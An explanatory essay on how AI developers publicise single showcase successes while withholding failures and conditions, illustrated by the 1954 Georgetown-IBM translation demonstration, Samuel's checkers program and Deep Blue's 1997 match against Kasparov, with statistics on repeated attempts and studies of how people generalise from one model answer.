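# Showcase Results and Selective Disclosure at AI Developers

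## What a single public success can show

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have introduced many of their systems to the public through one prestigious success, such as winning a match, solving a famous problem or setting a record score on a test. A *showcase result* is a single success that a developer chooses to publicise as evidence of what its system can do. *Systematic data* are results over a defined set of tasks and attempts, including the failures. A showcase result usually lacks the *denominator*, the number of problems or attempts from which the reported successes came. A system that solves five problems out of six is very different from one that solves five out of five thousand, but both can make the same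 headline.

A showcase result is an *existence proof*. It shows that something can happen at least once, but not how often. *Selective disclosure* means publishing favourable results while withholding the unfavourable ones, or the conditions that produced both. It requires no false statement. *Retirement* means withdrawing a system from competition, testing or use, so that outsiders can no longer examine it. The public had watched the 1997 version of Deep Blue play six match games, and after IBM retired it, nobody outside the company could arrange more.

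### What prestige buys

Few of the people whose decisions matter to a developer can test its systems properly, so they rely on what they hear. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), wrote that people use the scores in launch announcements to decide which laboratories are ahead, and often to decide which language model (a system that generates text) to use. In one of his examples, the announcement of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic reported that the model scored 86.8% on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But the GPT-4 figures dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had since released newer versions. Chan compared Opus with one of these and found that the OpenAI model did better on more than half of the tests with results for both. He did not accuse Anthropic of deceit, and from his own use he thought Opus was slightly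 better. But readers who ranked the models by the announcement were relying on a comparison that Anthropic had chosen.

The effect of a showcase is easiest to trace among customers. It plausibly also influences investors, who must often commit money before they can judge a technology, and researchers choosing an employer, who may want to work where the famous results happen. A company with a recent, well-known success will also find it easier to get a minister's attention. It is hard to measure how much any one showcase contributes, since companies raise money, hire and lobby for many reasons at once.

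A failure brings a developer none of the benefits of a public success. If a system works on a famous problem for a month and makes no progress, there is no news to report, and publishing the attempt may help rivals by showing them which approach to avoid. The developer bears all the drawbacks of disclosure, while outsiders get most of the benefit. Developers therefore have reason to keep quiet about failures, even though, in economic theory, buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

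### The case for showcases

Showcases still have value, and developers have respectable reasons for staging them. A public contest sets a goal that the developer cannot easily redefine afterwards. Kasparov's strength was on record before the match, IBM did not set the rules of chess, and anyone who could follow a game could check who had won. A research team working toward such a goal knows when it has failed, which is less true of a team trying to make a system "more intelligent".

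One success also refutes a claim of impossibility. When IBM's machine beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in May 1997, it disproved the claim that no computer could. That would be true however many attempts it had taken, and even if the machine had lost a rematch.

A single success is more informative to users who can tell when the system has succeeded. A mathematician with a reliable way of checking proofs can make good use of a system that fails nine times in ten, because they can discard the failures and keep the valid proof, losing only computing time. A patient who asks the same system for medical advice has no such way to tell good answers from bad ones. One example is enough to show that a system can do a task, but a claim that the system is safe covers every occasion on which someone will use it, so one use without an accident supports that claim only weakly.

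### Repeated attempts and selected scores

Suppose a system succeeds at a type of task 10% of the time, and its developer lets it try 20 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. Seven tries are enough to make a success more likely than not. The table gives the chance of at least one success for three systems of very different quality.

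| Success rate per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

An observer who hears only about a success learns little about how often the system succeeds. The observer might be unsure whether the system succeeds 90% of the time or 10%. If the developer announces a single try in advance and it succeeds, that success is strong evidence for the higher rate, because it is nine times as likely at 90% as at 10%. If the developer instead makes 20 tries in private and reports that one worked, at least one success was nearly certain at the higher rate and 88% likely at the lower one. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1.14, so the observer should hardly change their mind.

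The 88% figure assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the system solves one in ten problems every time and never solves the rest. Then 20 tries at one randomly chosen problem have the same 10% chance of producing a success as a single try. The developer would have to try 20 different problems to have an 88% chance, so a useful denominator has to include the number of problems as well as the number of attempts.

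*Best-of-n selection*, running n attempts or variants and reporting only the best, inflates scores in much the same way. A developer might train ten equally good variants of a model and give each a test on which luck alone spreads the scores in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. (Luck spreads scores by about this much on a test of 25 questions when the model has an even chance of getting each one right.) A single variant scores less than 15 points above its true level with probability 0.933. All ten do so with probability 0.933¹⁰, almost exactly one half, so there is an even chance that the best score is at least 15 points above the true level. The average excess is 15.4 points. With two variants it would be under 6 points, and with a hundred about 25.

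If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and picks the one with the best score, that variant's score on a fresh test should on average fall back to the level they all share. In practice variants do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true differences and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, about half the lead should remain on a second test. Longer tests reduce the effect of luck. On a test the size of MMLU, luck moves a score like Opus's by only about 0.3 points, so picking the best of ten near-identical variants gains little, though a gap of 0.4 points between two companies' models is not much bigger than the noise. Developers can make this kind of selection without outsiders seeing it, for instance by testing several variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

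### Experiments and public displays

What a success means depends on the conditions of the attempt as well as the number of attempts. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, distinguishes experiments from public displays. In an experiment, the people in charge do not know how it will turn out, and specialists who understand the set-up argue over what the result means. The organisers of a public display are already confident of the outcome and stage it to convince an audience that cannot judge the set-up for itself.

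His best-known case is a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy containers called flasks, which made the public uneasy. On 17 July 1984, the board ran a diesel train into a flask at 100 miles per hour while millions watched on television. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, speaking to the cameras just after the crash. He said people had told the board that they would not take the experts' word for it and wanted to see it done, and that if this did not persuade them, "they're not going to be convinced by anything."

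The flask did very well in the 1984 test. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020), engineers had pressurised the 50-ton flask to 100 pounds per square inch, and it lost 0.29 pounds per square inch. Garside writes in *Operation Smash Hit!*, an article for Britain's National Railway Museum, that the flask lay at an angle meant to represent the worst case.

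Greenpeace experts disputed that the test was the worst case. No rails ran beyond the point of impact, and a rail might have pierced the flask. The organisers had also removed the wheels from the wagon that held it, and wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact harder. Both features were visible on film, but when Collins showed the film to university audiences and asked them to find fault with the test, the audiences missed both every time.

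These objections do not show that the flasks were dangerous. The CEGB had also dropped, crushed and burned flasks, and Garside describes the crash as the last and most spectacular test in that series. An engineer assessing the flasks' safety would have studied the whole series, but viewers saw only the crash, and Marshall invited them to draw a general conclusion from it.

A public failure can mislead in the same way. In December 1984, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720 in California to test a kerosene designed to prevent fireballs. The aircraft burned, and newspapers and viewers concluded that the fuel did not work. Specialists were less sure, because a steel pylon had torn into an engine and made the crash harsher than planned, and because some passengers could have escaped a fire that looked worse than it was. Collins calls the general pattern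 "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he explains that the further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them.

AI showcases fall at various points between an experiment and a display. A match against a champion is partly an experiment, since the developer may lose in public. A video that a company films, edits and releases when it likes is a display. In both cases, the audience depends on the developer to know what help the system had, how much computing power it used and what happened on earlier attempts.

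### From one performance to general ability

Even an audience that knew all the conditions would still have to decide what else the system can do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that people get this step wrong. He distinguished performance, which is doing a particular task well, from competence, the wider understanding that we assume in a person who does the task well. A human chess champion can explain why a kind of move is good and teach it to someone else. The chess programs Brooks described beat every human player by searching through possible moves, but they could do neither. He also described a program that correctly captioned a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy but could not have told a robot where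 to reach to pick the baby up.

In a passage from *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks (2017) observes that we watch someone do one job and judge from that how good they would be at another. This works well for people, because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. Brooks argues that machines have different combinations of abilities, so the same inference can mislead us about them. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) also observes that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after a proof-of-concept demonstration.

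His examples are out of date. Current models locate objects in pictures and discuss chess strategy in ordinary language, and a reader who took his 2015 essay as a forecast would have underestimated the next decade's progress. His argument about inference still holds. One performance is weak evidence of general competence, and equally weak evidence that general competence is far off.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people who have seen a model answer one question revise their beliefs about how it will answer another. The paper calls this the *human generalization function*. Survey respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard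 test collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The survey did not name any model, so brand reputation did not affect the estimates.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers to the first question did not change anyone's belief about the second. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where a change was more likely, and then collected 18,972 judgements. People generalised consistently enough that BERT, shown one case where a belief had changed and one where it had not, could tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers were also more likely than right ones to change a person's belief about the next question, with probabilities of 0.46 and 0.32 by BERT's estimates. If that holds outside the survey, a developer that publishes its failures alongside its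 successes loses more from each failure than it gains from each success.

A model can do at least as well as another on every question and still serve its users worse. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it everything. If the questions divide equally among the three subjects, the second model gets a third of its work wrong. Real models had similar gaps. Meta's Llama-2, for example, computed an economic quantity correctly, which raised people's confidence that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed at basic arithmetic.

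Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. When wrong and right answers counted equally, GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, came first. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it does for a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% confident, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alpaca, a small, weak model, came first with 0.392. The gap is narrow and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the "expectations" at this stage were BERT's predictions of what people would believe. All eight models are long out of date. The result is better read as a demonstration that greater ability can bring false confidence than as a measure of how much it does so today.

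Other experiments provide evidence of the same habit. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing contrary evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), as summarised in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found that people wrongly assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for language models. This matters a good deal for showcases because developers tend to pick feats that are famous for being hard for humans.

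*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people as they used one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants carried part of their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher for the next. Within a task, participants corrected their estimates in the right direction, but about half as fast as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. The slow correction is more worrying for anyone whose first impression of a system comes from a showcase.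 However, these participants learned from using the assistant themselves, and a famous victory in the news may affect people differently.

People can also err toward distrust. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how strong test results may lead practitioners to expect the same gains on untested tasks, but it also cites experiments from 2015 in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This is some evidence for a developer's fear that people would respond to an honest record of failures with more distrust than the failures warrant.

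## Machine translation and checkers at IBM, 1954–1966

IBM was staging showcases more than forty years before Deep Blue. On 7 January 1954, the company demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English at its New York headquarters. An operator who knew no Russian typed sentences onto punched cards. The computer, an IBM 701, looked up the words, and a few seconds later a printer produced lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Earlier researchers had worked only on paper or with punched-card simulations, so the demonstration showed that a computer could translate at all.

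IBM had built the system with Georgetown University. Leon Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, led the work at Georgetown. His colleague Paul Garvin devised the language rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by John Hutchins, gives the fullest technical history. The system had six rules and a 250-entry dictionary. The developers had picked the sixty-odd sentences beforehand, and the dictionary covered only the words those sentences needed.

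### One sentence, rule by rule

Russian uses word endings for much of what English expresses with "of", "by" and "to". Garvin therefore split some words into a stem and an ending, each with its own dictionary entry. An entry held one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first number determined which rule the program applied. The program checked the other two when it applied rules to neighbouring entries.

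One of the sentences that newspapers quoted most was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program handled it as follows.

| Entry | English choices | What the program checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | the next entry has code 222, so take the second choice | angle |
| -a | of / blank | no code 23 just before, so take the first choice and move it in front | of angle |
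| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | nothing | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | the next word has code 25, so take the second choice | the relation |
| -yem | by / blank | no code 23 just before | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of / blank | no code 23 just before | of length |
| dug- and -yi | arc; of / blank | no code 23 just before | of arc |
| k | to / for | the next entry has code 221, so take the first choice | to |
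| radyius- | radius | nothing | radius |
| -u | to / blank | *k* has code 23, so take the blank | (nothing) |

The printer then typed "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The program did assemble this sentence piece by piece, and it chose sensibly between "coal" and "angle" by checking the ending. But Russian has no articles, and the program put "the" before "relation" only because Garvin had attached a 25 to the ending of the next word. The program looked at adjacent words and matched numbers, without distinguishing nouns from verbs or finding the subject of a sentence.

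The verb *yavlyayetsya* shows the weakness. It can mean "is", "constitutes" or "appears", depending on context. The dictionary offered only "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" because the demonstration included the sentence "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." With that code, the program would have begun its translation of a sentence meaning "Vladimir is the director" with "Vladimir appears", even if Garvin had added more words to the dictionary. In a sentence about "the science of oxygen compounds", the program used the code on "compounds", although the subject of the verb was "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

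The sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Within those limits, the chemistry examples could be generalised to some extent. Most followed patterns such as "They produce starch out of potatoes", so adding a new substance to the dictionary would have given new correct sentences. The dozen or so sentences on general subjects were harder to extend because they depended on codes fitted to their particular words. All three sentences that IBM quoted in full in its press release came from this second group, which reporters also preferred because their readers could judge the English.

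### Forecasts and newspaper reports

IBM disclosed how small the system was. Its press release, *701 Translator* (1954), gave the number of words and rules, and repeated Dostert's description of the event as "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Dostert warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. A careful reader could also have learned that the linguists wrote the sentences first and then worked out how to place the codes to give the right English. They had also tested the procedure by giving the sentences and instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and who translated the sentences correctly by hand. The developers therefore had good reason to expect success by the time reporters arrived, which makes the event closer to one of Collins's public displays than to an experiment.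 Nobody reported a trial on sentences that the linguists had not prepared.

The forecasts were much bolder. Dostert predicted that electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three years". He thought that roughly a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature. Cuthbert Hurd, who directed IBM's side of the project, told the *New York Times* that IBM would design a special translating machine and have it ready in three to five years.

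In a front-page *Times* story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) reported the 250-word limit but saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Storing more words would not have been enough. Each new word with two meanings needed codes that gave the right answer beside every other word, and six rules that looked only at neighbouring words could not supply them. The disclosure was still easy to misread, because a reader who took dictionary size to be the main limit would know that a computer could easily hold a bigger dictionary. In the *New York Herald Tribune*, Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, wrote that once the Russian words were in the machine "no human mind intervened". That was true of the few seconds he watched, but Garvin had made most of the difficult decisions when he wrote the codes.

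The reported speed was also misleading. In its press release, IBM advertised two and a half lines a second, which the *Christian Science Monitor* repeated as the rate of translation. That figure matches the speed of the printer, which ran at 150 lines a minute. Further down the release, IBM said a whole sentence took six or seven seconds.

Some journalists were more careful. A week after the demonstration, the *Monitor*'s editors pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words and wondered whether the results would sound stiff. Other researchers in the field objected to announcing research through newspapers and to showing a system so far from complete.

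### The money and the ALPAC report

Dostert also wanted funds for research at Georgetown, which Hutchins considers probably his more important aim. The demonstration helped bring them in, though perhaps less directly than the usual story suggests. Hutchins describes money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), passed through the National Science Foundation, as the immediate result. But the first government grant to Georgetown listed in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) dates from 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. It was for $100,000, of which the CIA supplied $65,000. Georgetown's listed grants total about $1.7 million. The new team examined the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

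The publicity also encouraged groups to start or expand in the United States, Britain and Italy, and Soviet researchers published accounts of the six rules. By 1956 a Moscow institute had its own small English–Russian system. Its dictionary recorded whether a word was a noun, verb or adjective, so its builders could extend the system to new subjects, which the Georgetown method did not allow.

The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 at the request of the agencies paying for the research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The committee asked whether the government needed machine translation and whether the existing systems were any good.

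The psychologist John Carroll took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told which came from a machine. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Carroll also tested fidelity by asking how much a reader learned from the original, or a careful translation of it, after reading the version under test. The ranking was the same. A few machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so someone choosing the examples could have made the machine translations look much better than they were.

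Readers took about twice as long to read unedited machine translation as human translation, and ALPAC estimated the cost of the delay. Human translation from a government service cost $21.60 per thousand Russian words, $13.97 more than the $7.63 for unedited machine translation. But each reader of the machine version lost time worth about 80 cents per thousand words, so it cost more overall once it had 18 readers. One agency prepared 175 copies of most of its translations. Paying people to correct the machine output made it readable but raised its cost above that of the government service's human translation. The committee found no shortage of translators. It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and recommended supporting research on language as a science and developing practical aids for human translators.

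In its report, ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems, including a descendant of Georgetown's, next to eleven sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and invited readers to notice that the older translations read better. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this compared general systems working on unprepared text with a small model built for its own sentences. His criticism of the layout is fair, since a casual reader would conclude that the field had gone backwards. But the committee described the early results as coming from "simple or selected text", called them "deceptively encouraging", and attached no practical significance to such results.

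American government funding for machine translation largely stopped for about twenty years after the report, though Georgetown's had already ended in 1963. Hutchins blames part of the damage on the 1954 publicity because it led outsiders to expect good automatic translation within a few years. The publicity probably made the disappointment worse. But the committee based its case on Carroll's ratings, the costs and the supply of translators, and that case would have been just as strong without the demonstration.

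### Samuel's checkers program

IBM's other early showcase had a sounder technical basis. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote a checkers (draughts) program for the 701 that improved with practice. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built the much stronger checkers program Chinook, recounts its history in an extract in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The program first appeared on television on 24 February 1956. Schaeffer writes that IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged for shareholders to see it and predicted that IBM's stock would rise by fifteen points, which it did.

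The story is widely repeated but poorly documented. A biography, the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, has Watson make the remark just before a demonstration and does not mention shareholders. It identifies him as Thomas Watson Sr., the "founder and president", although his son was president by 1956. Neither version gives the share price before or after, or the period in which it rose. The traceable sources are late. The biography draws on a 1991 article, and *Didn't Samuel Solve That Game?* (Schaeffer, 1997) lists a 1992 obituary of Samuel among its references. The anecdote is reasonable evidence that Samuel's circle remembered Watson saying something like it, but very weak evidence that a checkers program raised IBM's share price.

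In July 1959 Samuel described his methods at length in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published in IBM's research journal. The program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. It stored positions with their scores so that it could reuse them in later games. It also adjusted the weights in its scoring formula, partly by playing against a copy of itself. Samuel's central claim, as a second biography also titled *Arthur Lee Samuel* quotes it, was that a computer could learn to play better checkers "than can be played by the person who wrote the program". That is a much smaller claim than beating a champion, and other researchers could study the method behind it. IBM promoted the program and published its workings within a few years, so a company could seek publicity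 without keeping its methods secret.

### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1961 the editors of an anthology on artificial intelligence asked Samuel to describe the best game his program had played. He used the request as a reason to challenge a strong opponent, Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program beat Nealey in 1962.

Nealey's reputation grew as people retold the story. IBM's *Research News* called him a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". The IEEE Computer Society biography describes him as the reigning state champion and fourth in the national rankings. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, four years after the game, and had not played in the leading national events. IBM's later account, *The games that helped AI evolve*, is more careful and calls him a "self-described" checkers master.

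Because Samuel had published every move, Schaeffer could check the game with Chinook more than thirty years later. It was heading for a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he took the last guarding piece off his back row and let the program gain a king. Nine moves later the program made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Samuel's published notes call the program's mistake a masterstroke, and Nealey afterwards wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep". Schaeffer has a personal stake, since the legend of Samuel's program later cost him research money, but anyone with a strong checkers program can repeat his analysis.

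Nealey won the rematch the following year with one win and five draws, played by post over more than five months. IBM was still willing to show the program publicly in 1966, when it sponsored the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury on condition that both men also play the computer. Each played it four times, and it lost all eight games. Across the fifteen games in Schaeffer's account, the program won one, drew five and lost nine.

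People remembered the single win. Popular magazines in the 1970s described computers as unbeatable at checkers, and researchers largely left the game for chess. In 1992, Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his proposal for research on checkers. The official began by asking whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years earlier.

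## Deep Blue's win over Kasparov and its retirement

Most researchers who gave up on checkers turned to chess, as did IBM. In 1989 the company hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had worked on chess machines at Carnegie Mellon University. Their machine Deep Thought lost a two-game match of fast chess to Garry Kasparov that year. Its successor, Deep Blue, lost a six-game match to him in February 1996. It won a six-game rematch in May 1997, after which IBM withdrew it from chess.

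### How the machine chose a move

Deep Blue searched ahead and scored positions in the same basic way as Samuel's checkers program, but much faster. Hsu designed a chip that generated moves, scored positions and controlled the search. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips attached to a parallel computer with 30 general-purpose processors. It examined about 200 million positions a second, which typically let it search six to eight moves ahead, and much further in some positions.

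In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu says the project began with an interest in speed alone. After losing in 1996, the team decided the machine had too little chess knowledge. A grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, tested it full-time from August 1996. He played it daily, taking back his own moves until he found one that exposed a weakness, and the engineers then changed how the machine scored positions.

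One lesson Benjamin taught the engineers was that it can be better to line up pieces behind a closed file, a column of the board that still has pawns on it, and keep the option of opening it later. Beginners' books advise putting a rook on a file that is already open. Hsu built a bonus for Benjamin's approach into the new chip. By 1997 the scoring formula had thousands of terms, and people had done most of the tuning.

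Tuning by hand could also go wrong. Just before the 1997 match, the team raised all the king-safety weights further than it realised. The scores reached their upper limit, so the machine could not distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. Hsu blames this for an odd decision in the first game.

### The 1996 and 1997 matches

In 1996, Deep Blue won the first game of its match against Kasparov, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2. Before the 1997 match, most experts predicted that he would again score at least four points out of six. In IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*, Campbell recalls that he was confident the new version was much better than the old one but did not expect it to win. Because the result was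 uncertain, the match was closer to one of Collins's experiments than to a public display, and IBM had already lost the 1996 match in front of the world's press.

Kasparov knew much less about Deep Blue than IBM could learn about him. His games were public, while IBM prepared in secret and refused his request to see other games that Deep Blue had played. He practised against commercial programs instead. The rules also let IBM's team modify the program between games, which it did to fix weaknesses that appeared during the match. Kasparov was therefore playing against the engineers as well as the machine, and the program was slightly different by the time it won the last game. The rule was not obviously unfair, since human players also adapt between games.

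Kasparov won game 1, Deep Blue won game 2, and the next three games were draws. Deep Blue won game 6 in 19 moves after Kasparov allowed it to sacrifice a knight for an attack on his king. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who watched in New York, judged in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he had mixed up the order of two opening moves. Kasparov later said, as quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, that he knew his move invited the sacrifice but expected a machine not to give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight.

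This was a reasonable bet against the programs he knew. In October 1996 Gennadi Timoshenko, a grandmaster who had once assisted Kasparov, successfully defended the same position against the commercial program Fritz, which had a human helper. Hsu says other programs lost from the attacking side because they took back a pawn and let the attack fade, and he thinks even the 1996 Deep Blue would have lost. But his team had examined the position about two months before the match, and the new version gave the attack so much weight that it rated its own position as better. Kasparov might not have made the bet if IBM had let him study the machine's games.

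### Game 2 and the logs

The most serious dispute concerned game 2. Kasparov chose a closed position, in which blocked pawns usually make calculation less useful to a computer, but Deep Blue outplayed him anyway. On move 37 it passed up winning material and moved a bishop to the centre, which left him with no counterplay. He resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. The next day his assistants told him that he could have drawn by checking Deep Blue's king indefinitely.

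Kasparov could not understand how a machine that found the bishop move had then missed the draw. After game 3, he suggested in front of the audience that human players might have chosen some of its moves. IBM denied this and said people had intervened only between games.

Schaeffer, who had built the checkers program Chinook, and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to a chess programmer. Deep Blue's first choice was to move its queen and win material. A deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return, so it kept searching, for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three. The benefits of the bishop move were within the depth it could search. The drawing line was slightly too long for it to find, and Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov had missed it too.

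Hsu's account of Benjamin's work fits this explanation. In game 2, Deep Blue lined up its pieces behind a closed file and kept threatening to open it, so Kasparov had to defend for most of the game. A grandmaster's judgement shaped this play, but Hsu had built it into the chip before the match.

Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's calculations, which would have let him compare the moves it considered with the moves it played. IBM refused. He complained in *Time* on 26 May, two weeks after the match, that he still did not have the complete set. IBM later published the logs on the internet. Kasparov had no evidence of cheating beyond the moves themselves, and the technical explanation is convincing. But IBM could have given the logs to a neutral referee during the match without revealing anything to Kasparov. By waiting, it left doubters to rely on records that only IBM had held.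 A better check would have been to rerun the same positions on the same machine with an outsider present, which required IBM's help.

IBM was Kasparov's opponent and also the match's sponsor, so it paid the supposedly impartial officials. Schaeffer and Plaat do not question the officials' integrity, and they note that Kasparov did not complain about the same arrangement in 1996, when he won.

### The rematch that IBM declined

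In the *Time* article, Kasparov challenged IBM to a match of ten games over 20 days that autumn, with the whole prize going to the winner. Before the match, he wanted the logs of ten games played by Deep Blue against a neutral opponent with his representative present. He also wanted someone other than IBM to organise the match. Kasparov had just lost and was asking for terms that suited him, but his requests for independent organisers and for games to study addressed real faults in the May match.

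In *Blue funk*, his *Spectator* chess column of 4 October, Keene (1997) reported that IBM had turned Kasparov down and retired Deep Blue. An IBM spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." Kasparov replied that each side had won one match. He compared IBM to an investor cashing in on the stock market and said its decision contradicted its talk of a scientific experiment.

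IBM used Deep Blue for database research at its Watson Research Center for four years before retiring it in 2001, according to a Reuters report, CIOL's *IBM Deep Blue shifted to museum*. Reuters interviewed Campbell, who by then led IBM's database research and should have known what happened to the machine. Keene had also written in 1997 that it was moving to financial and medical data analysis. After retiring it, IBM gave one of its two towers to the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History. The other is listed in the catalogue of the Computer History Museum in California, under *Deep Blue*. The years of research are missing from the common version, in which IBM dismantled the machine after the victory, and from the company's own history page, IBM's *Deep Blue*, which says it retired to the Smithsonian.

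Deep Blue played its last chess in 1997 but remained in use until 2001. IBM still had the computer when it refused a rematch, and chose to use it for something else.

### Hsu's attempt to arrange another match

Hsu thought the team owed Kasparov a rematch, and he tried to arrange one after leaving IBM in October 1999. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999), a listener's post on a computer-chess forum, describes a talk he gave at Microsoft that month. Hsu was looking for private money to build a chess card for an ordinary PC. He hoped to play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002 and put his chances of winning above 50%.

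*Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a Malaysian newspaper column, summarises Hsu's account of what followed, which he gave in an open letter in January 2000. Hsu had spent "a small personal fortune" on the rights to the chip. He then wrote to Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, who immediately ruled out a match for the world title and would not commit to any other kind. After more emails, Hsu asked whether he could assume that Kasparov was no longer interested, and Williams answered that "Gary does not want to be involved in any way." Hsu gave up because he doubted that sponsors would now believe a match would take place.

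This is one side's account, and Hsu admitted that he did not know Kasparov's reasons. Still, it weakens the impression that Kasparov wanted another match on any terms. But Hsu was offering a match against a machine that did not exist yet, not a rematch with Deep Blue, and IBM would not have been the opponent.

### Publicity and the share price

Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM estimated its free publicity at $250 million for the 1996 match and $500 million for the 1997 match. Keene cites unnamed experts who put the 1997 figure at $200 million. Neither account explains how the figures were calculated. Such estimates usually measure what equivalent advertising would have cost rather than any increase in sales. Because the two 1997 figures differ by a factor of 2.5, they show at most that the publicity was worth far more than the $1.1 million prize fund, of which the winner's $700,000 went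 back to IBM.

The match's press room was designed for 90 people, but over 300 journalists obtained accreditation. Five of the six games sold out in a hall that seated up to 500. The match website received 22 million hits in the last hour of play, though a single visitor could generate many hits.

IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after game 2, and Schaeffer and Plaat report a rise of more than $10, to a new high, around the end of the match. This is better evidence than the story about Samuel's checkers program, because they were writing within weeks. But share prices move for many reasons, so how much the match contributed is a guess. Estimating its effect would require at least a comparison with similar companies over the same days, which their account doesn't include.

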